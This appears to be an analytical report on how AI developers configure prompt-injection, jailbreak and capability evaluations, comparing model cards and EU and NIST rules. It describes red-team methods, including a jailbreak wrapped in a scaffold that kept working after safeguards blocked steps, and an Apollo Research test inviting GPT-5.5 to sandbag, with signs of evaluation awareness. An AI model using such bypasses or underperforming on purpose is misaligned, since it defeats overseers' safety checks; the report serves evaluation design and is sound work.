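For Meta, VentureBeat's comparison covers LlamaFirewall, a set of protections that developers can add to an agent. On the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark, LlamaFirewall cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. Meta publishes model weights and other developers decide what to build around them, so it makes sense to test the guardrails separately. But the result doesn't show how safe any finished agent is, and attackers can study a public benchmark's defences in advance. VentureBeat found no card for a closed Meta model. Its evidence concerns the Llama family, so it doesn't show how Meta tests its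 newer Muse Spark models.

Anthropic has moved in the other direction since June, leaving the production safeguards out of its coding and computer-use tests for Opus 5.5.

### Comparing Claude with its rivals

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 also compares Claude with other companies' models on a prompt injection benchmark. Claude ran without Anthropic's additional safeguards, while the testers reached the other models through the public endpoints that customers use, which may have had their own safeguards.

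If rival models' endpoints had filters, the comparison puts Claude at a disadvantage. Suppose a rival model follows 10% of injected instructions and a filter at its endpoint stops half of them, so the benchmark records 5%. Claude, with a rate of 4% and no filter, would look only slightly better, although the rival model itself follows injected instructions two and a half times as often. The comparison would also underrate Anthropic's finished products, which usually have safeguards. If the endpoints had no filters, the comparison of models would be fair in this respect.

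Anthropic can defend this choice on practical grounds, since it can't switch off another company's filters. The choice also has some promotional value, because a lead over rivals that may have had help from filters is more convincing than a lead over rivals tested without them. If a rival came out ahead, however, Anthropic could cite the filters as a possible reason, and nobody outside the rival company could easily tell whether the model or the filter was responsible.

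Results from different cards are also hard to combine. Anthropic reports its browser agent at 0% with auto mode on, and OpenAI reports 8.5% for Astra over 15 attempts. The agents faced different attacks on different surfaces, and each company has an incentive to advertise the figure for its best-protected product.

### The choices side by side

The table summarizes the main tests. "Off" means the developer removed the safeguards around the model. The model may still refuse requests because of its training.

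| Developer | Report and date | Purpose | Scaffold or access | Safeguards | Unstated or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 card, May 2026 | Hacking ability | Bare model and shipped version | Off and on | How the classifiers handle disguised requests |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 card, July 2026 | Injection in the browser | Cowork | Off and on | Rate with probes but not auto mode |
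| Anthropic | Opus 5 card, July 2026 | Injection compared with rivals | Public endpoints for rivals | Off for Claude | Which filters the rivals had |
| OpenAI | Astra card, September 2026 | High level in biology | Various prompts and scaffolds | Refusals counted as right answers | Which setup gave each score |
| OpenAI | Astra card, September 2026 | Critical level in biology | Analysis tools, depending on the test | Helpful-only model also tested | Computing budget |
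| OpenAI | Astra card, September 2026 | Critical level in cybersecurity, expert tests | Codex with up to 64 subagents | Not stated | Which cyber restrictions applied |
| OpenAI | *Path to Astra*, September 2026 | Exploit development | Daybreak Blue | Reduced | Sol's level of access |
| OpenAI | Astra card, September 2026 | Jailbreak benchmarks | Model alone | Off | Rate for the complete product |
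| OpenAI | Astra card, September 2026 | Jailbreak red teaming | Extra information for attackers | On | Share of attempts that succeeded |
| OpenAI | Astra card, September 2026 | Injection, Gray Swan | Coding, tool-use and graphical agents | "Enabled" for Astra | What this covers, and whether Sol had it |
| OpenAI | Dots appendix, September 2026 | Injection by email | Dots | Confirmation policy on | Whether other monitors were active |
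| Google | Framework, April 2026 | Capability thresholds | Not fixed by the definition | Off by definition | Scaffold and budget |
| Google | Argon tests reported by Punto Informatico, October 2026 | Injection | Not reported | Not reported | Surface and number of attempts |
| Meta | LlamaFirewall results reported by VentureBeat, June 2026 | Injection | AgentDojo tasks | Off and on | Rate for a finished product |

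### What readers cannot look up

Longer reports don't necessarily make the configuration easier to find. Argon's safety report has 217 pages. Mowshowitz thinks publishing that much is the right approach and considers the model's resistance to prompt injection "world class", but he often couldn't tell what the scores meant. He also complains that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that the new model always came out ahead, and he says the clearest case was sycophancy. Changing the comparison model can make a release look better as effectively as changing the safeguards, even if every score is correct.

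Shorter model cards sometimes refer readers to other documents. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, for example, refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its evaluation approach. This avoids repetition when nothing has changed, but readers have to rely on a document about the older model to learn how Google tested the newer one.

On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, the benchmark of medical conversations, because of a "misconfiguration" in the earlier runs. Astra's card, though detailed, doesn't explain what was misconfigured, so other testers can't check whether they have made the same mistake. The dated change log does show that the scores changed, so readers who find two versions can see why.

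Some versions of a model may get no report. The business magazine Fortune reported that when Google published a brief model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it said it would release a fuller safety report once per model family. A critic worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. Fortune also reported criticism of Meta's similarly short card for Llama 4, and noted that OpenAI had released no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider it a frontier model.

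The same problem arises when a company sells one model with different restrictions. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* reports Google's announcement that trusted defenders and its own teams would receive Argon "without cyber guardrails". Defenders need this version because guardrails can block legitimate security work. The article also reports that Argon scored 68% on CWE-bench v1, which measures how well a model repairs security flaws. To judge whether that score applies to the version they use, security teams would need to know whether the unrestricted or the public version was tested.

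## Matching the configuration to the claim

Testers can avoid much of this confusion by deciding what a result should show before they choose a setup. OpenAI made this the main recommendation of its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators. The government testers in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly tell evaluators to start from the reason for the test, because every later decision, including the choice of statistic, depends on it. They suggest averages for typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk.

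### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI's playbook covers claims about capability, comparisons between models, and claims about safeguards. For a capability claim, such as "this agent can take over a small company's network", testers should use the strongest credible setup, with the scaffold, tools and budget a capable user would reasonably choose. If performance is still rising at the largest budget they try, they should report the score as a lower bound.

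To claim that one model outperforms another, testers need to keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. They can run every model in one scaffold or in a fixed set of scaffolds chosen beforehand. OpenAI gives the example of METR, which uses the same few standard scaffolds to estimate the length of task that each model can complete. When METR expanded its tasks and moved to new testing software, it retested models in the new setup to keep the scores comparable. A shared scaffold can still favour one model, as Starace's results for Opus and GPT-5.5 showed. Testers who tune a scaffold for each model should say that they are comparing whole systems.

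Testing a claim about safeguards requires the strongest credible attack that the stated adversary could carry out. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts found a jailbreak that worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a scaffold that inserted the jailbreak into each request and kept using it after the safeguards blocked a step. Testers who only typed prompts by hand could have missed how much an organised attacker could do with one jailbreak.

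A hypothetical example shows why OpenAI warns against testing with too large a budget. Suppose each attempt costs $50 and succeeds 1% of the time, so a success costs $5,000 on average. An attacker willing to spend $5,000 can make 100 attempts and has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A test that allowed 10,000 attempts would make success look certain, although that many attempts would cost the attacker $500,000. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success where testers can measure it.

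None of the three categories covers how much harm occurs in ordinary use. A claim that fewer than one session in 10,000 ends in harm needs a sample of real settings and tasks, which neither the strongest setup nor a shared one provides. OpenAI asks capability testers to run at least a baseline in Codex because users are likely to rely on Codex, but the purpose is still to measure what the model can do.

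The playbook also leaves claims about propensity unresolved. A tester who wants to know whether an agent would ever deceive a stranger has good reason to try long, permissive runs like AISI's, but these won't show how often customers' agents do it. Until researchers know more, the safest course is probably to test several setups and report each result separately. Averaging the results could hide changes in opposite directions, as it did for sycophancy in Gringras's study.

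OpenAI has an interest in these rules because outside evaluators will apply them to its models. A developer could use words such as "credible" and "reasonably" to dismiss a damaging result as the product of an unrealistic setup. OpenAI also gives evaluators guidance on elicitation, and the baseline it requests promotes its own product. But much of the advice makes OpenAI's models harder to judge safe, because it calls for strong elicitation, and weak elicitation usually makes a model look safer. Evaluators can protect themselves by writing down the adversary and the budget before they see any results, and by trying at least one scaffold that the developer did not recommend.

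### What high and low results support

A low result in a well-run worst-case test is strong evidence of safety against the stated attacker. The evidence weakens if real attackers have more time or skill than the testers did. It also stops applying when the product gains something the test lacked, such as a payment tool.

A high worst-case result shows that the harm is possible, so the developer next needs to find out how likely it is. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, lists relevant considerations, including how many malicious actors exist, what motivates them, and what they could already do with other tools. The developer of an open-weight model has to determine this likelihood before release. If the possible harm is catastrophic and its likelihood very uncertain, acting on the worst-case result alone may be sensible.

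When a shipped product does badly on realistic tasks, its users already have a problem, and nobody can blame the result on unusual settings. The developer still has to find the cause, and testing only the finished product may not show whether the model, the scaffold or a weak filter is responsible.

A low result for a shipped product can show that users face little harm from the tasks and attacks in the test. But it is weak evidence that the product would withstand a determined attacker who studies it, as the professional red-teamers' results against Opus 4.5 showed.

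Many recent models do badly when tested in a worst-case configuration but well in the configuration that ships. Their safety then depends on the safeguards and on users' settings, so testers need to find out how well these withstand a strong attack.

### Testing both factors together

Suppose testers plant malicious emails in the assistant's inbox. They test with safeguards on and off, using either an ordinary attack already in circulation or the strongest one a skilled team can devise within its budget. The success rates in this example are invented.

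| | Safeguards on | Safeguards off | Share of successes that safeguards remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 2% | 10% | 80% |
| Strongest attack | 12% | 40% | 70% |

A tester who ran only the ordinary attack with safeguards on would report a 2% attack success rate and might call the product safe. That tester would not learn that a skilled attacker succeeds six times as often, or that the model is much more vulnerable without the safeguards. A tester who ran only the strongest attack with safeguards off would report 40% and might recommend delaying the release, without knowing that the safeguards stop most of these attacks.

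The other two cells are also misleading on their own. The 10% rate is five times what customers face from ordinary attacks but only a quarter of the worst case. The 12% rate correctly describes a skilled attacker's chances against the finished product, but it doesn't show whether attacks fail mainly because the model resists them or because the safeguards block them. The developer needs to know that before it loosens a filter.

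Two honest testers could thus publish attack success rates of 2% and 40% for the same assistant. The testers used different safeguard settings and different attacks, and both contribute to the twentyfold difference. For an ordinary attack, switching off the safeguards multiplies the success rate by five, and using the strongest attack then multiplies it by four. In the opposite order, using the strongest attack multiplies the rate by six, and switching off the safeguards then multiplies it by about 3.3. The safeguards' share of the difference depends on the attack, so readers can't work it out from the two published figures alone.

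Testing three cells can still lead to a wrong estimate. A team that skipped the strongest attack with safeguards on might assume that safeguards always stop 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. It would then predict a success rate of 8%, when the true rate is 12%.

The table still doesn't show which attack does more damage overall. If the assistant has ten million users and 1% of them receive an ordinary attack each month, that makes 100,000 attacks, and at a 2% success rate 2,000 of them succeed. If only 100 users receive the strongest attack, about 12 of those attacks succeed. Each of them would have to do about 167 times as much damage as a successful ordinary attack to cause the same total harm. This is plausible if the targets are finance directors, but testers need evidence about real attacks to know whether it is true.

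### What the four cells cost

With 500 attempts per cell, the design takes 2,000 attempts. The expected numbers of successes with and without safeguards are 10 and 50 for the ordinary attack and 60 and 200 for the strongest. Ten successes in 500 attempts are compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 4%, so the 80% reduction is uncertain. A team would need about 3,200 independent attempts per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting that safeguards work less well against the strongest attack (a 70% reduction rather than 80%). Most of the uncertainty comes from the 2% cell, which is easy to enlarge because ordinary attacks already exist and a program can run them.

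Finding the strongest attack takes much more work than running it. Suppose each of the two ordinary cells takes two person-days to set up and check, while each of the other two needs two specialists for 20 working days to develop the strongest attack. The four cells then take 84 person-days, 80 of them for the two searches. The team could save up to 40 person-days by reusing the attacks it found with safeguards off. But those attacks were never adapted to the safeguards and might succeed only 5% of the time with safeguards on. The safeguards would then appear to stop almost 90% of attacks instead of the correct 70%.

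A team with little money can start by testing the strongest attack with safeguards off. If the attack almost never succeeds, the team can usually stop, because the other three rates should be low too unless the safeguards introduce a weakness of their own. If it often succeeds, the most useful next test is the same attack with safeguards on.

NIST suggests a different way to save money when testing for dangerous capabilities: start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. This works if the cheap task is easier than the real one, because an agent that fails an easy task will probably fail a hard one. It doesn't work for attacks, because the cheap test uses a weaker attacker, and an assistant that resists stock attack emails may still fall for a tailored one.

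### What official rules require

European rules call for testing that matches both attackers' means and the expected context of use. The main text is the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers models that could pose systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of AI developers, also interprets the code's elicitation provision as requiring both.

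The expected context extends beyond the developer's own products. It includes uses that the developer is planning or considering, and known uses of similar models if the developer can't rule out that its own model will be used in a similar way. A company that sells only access to a model, but knows that people run comparable models in OpenClaw with a command line, would therefore have to consider that setup too.

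Other provisions also cover both ends of the range. When signatories assess systemic risk, they must consider widely used versions of a model as well as the most advanced ones, including those with few or no safeguards. Evaluators must have adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. If a decision to accept a risk depends on particular safeguards, signatories must test them under adversarial pressure and consider whether they will become less effective. The code's examples of how to show that a result is sound include repeating a test while varying the strength of the prompts or the safeguards, which is very similar to the two-by-two design.

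These requirements don't call for an estimate of everyday harm. The provision on matching the context of use covers elicitation and aims partly to avoid underestimating the model, while the code covers risk estimation in a separate measure. A signatory might also argue that one strong setup, with the product's own tools, satisfies both requirements, since the provision doesn't explicitly require separate runs. That setup could be a good capability test, but it wouldn't show how the shipped product behaves with its safeguards on. An assistant that leaks one customer's email would also probably fall outside the code's definition of systemic risk.

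The code's elicitation requirement extends to propensities, so a developer can sign the code without having an agreed method for meeting that part. Signing is voluntary, because developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission can begin enforcement.

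NIST's January 2025 draft on misuse makes similar, though voluntary, recommendations. Developers should maximise a model's performance in capability tests and allow for any gap between their own resources and an attacker's. For safeguards, NIST recommends a well-resourced red team working in a realistic deployment context. If the team has less time or expertise than the attackers, the developer can compensate by giving it extra access or an easier task. NIST also suggests testing the model with and without safeguards, and as part of a finished system. The draft covers only deliberate misuse, so it doesn't deal with an agent that deletes files by accident.

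Later American drafts leave more of the choice to the tester. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft that covers agents and begins with the tester's objectives. In August, NIST published a draft framework that helps organisations build tests around their own objectives (ANSI, 2026). This flexibility lets testers match the setup to the claim, but an organisation that only asks how its product performs for typical users may never test the worst case.

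NIST's misuse draft also gives some help when the two kinds of test give different results. It recommends estimating the likelihood and impact of each threat, then leaving a margin of safety that is larger when the harm is more severe or less certain. It doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

### What a report has to state

Readers can interpret a result only if they know which claim it supports and how the testers produced it. For the 12% cell in the invented example, a sufficient report might contain the following:

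| Detail | Entry for the 12% result |
|---|---|
| Claim | How well the finished product withstands a skilled outsider |
| Attacker | Two specialists with 20 working days, who can send emails but can't change settings or read the model's reasoning |
| System | Model version and reasoning setting; the product's own scaffold, dated 1 September; access to mail and a browser |
| Permissions and safeguards | Default permissions; input filter and confirmation prompts on; the simulated user approves every request |
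| Budget | Ten attempts at each of 50 scenarios; up to two million tokens per attempt |
| Result | 60 of 500 attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 14 scenarios |
| Search | 30 types of attack tried; the final rate measured on new scenarios |
| Scoring | A program checks whether private data left the mailbox |
| Validity checks | Testers read all successful runs and a sample of failures; the model mentioned being tested in 8% of runs |
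| Differences from real use | Small, artificial inboxes with no spam filter |

Most of these entries come from OpenAI's list of details that reports should include. The entry on the search follows the international network's advice to record which settings testers tried, which they discarded and why. Without that entry, readers can't tell whether the 12% came from a long search or from the first attack that worked. The last entry reflects the EU code, which treats documenting how a test environment differs from reality as one way to show that the results apply outside the test.

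Reports need to describe the task format and scoring method in more detail than they usually do. Gringras found that asking otherwise identical questions with or without multiple-choice options changed most of the safety scores by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The share of answers that resisted the user's opinion was 19.6 points higher without options. Two reports can therefore give results for the same benchmark and model that measure different things. The gap doesn't mean that the models became safer without options, because the two formats also used different scoring methods.

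Validity checks can change how strong the evidence from a good score is. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness that its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control condition. Reporting only the correct answers would have made the result look more reassuring than it was.

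Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some details, and OpenAI makes an exception for security and confidentiality. Under the EU code, signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for the EU's AI Office, but they need to publish only a high-level account of the results and safeguards, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer could therefore follow the code without telling customers which configuration it tested. Publishing the text of a successful attack could help criminals, but they would gain little from learning that the filter was on or that the testers made 500 attempts.
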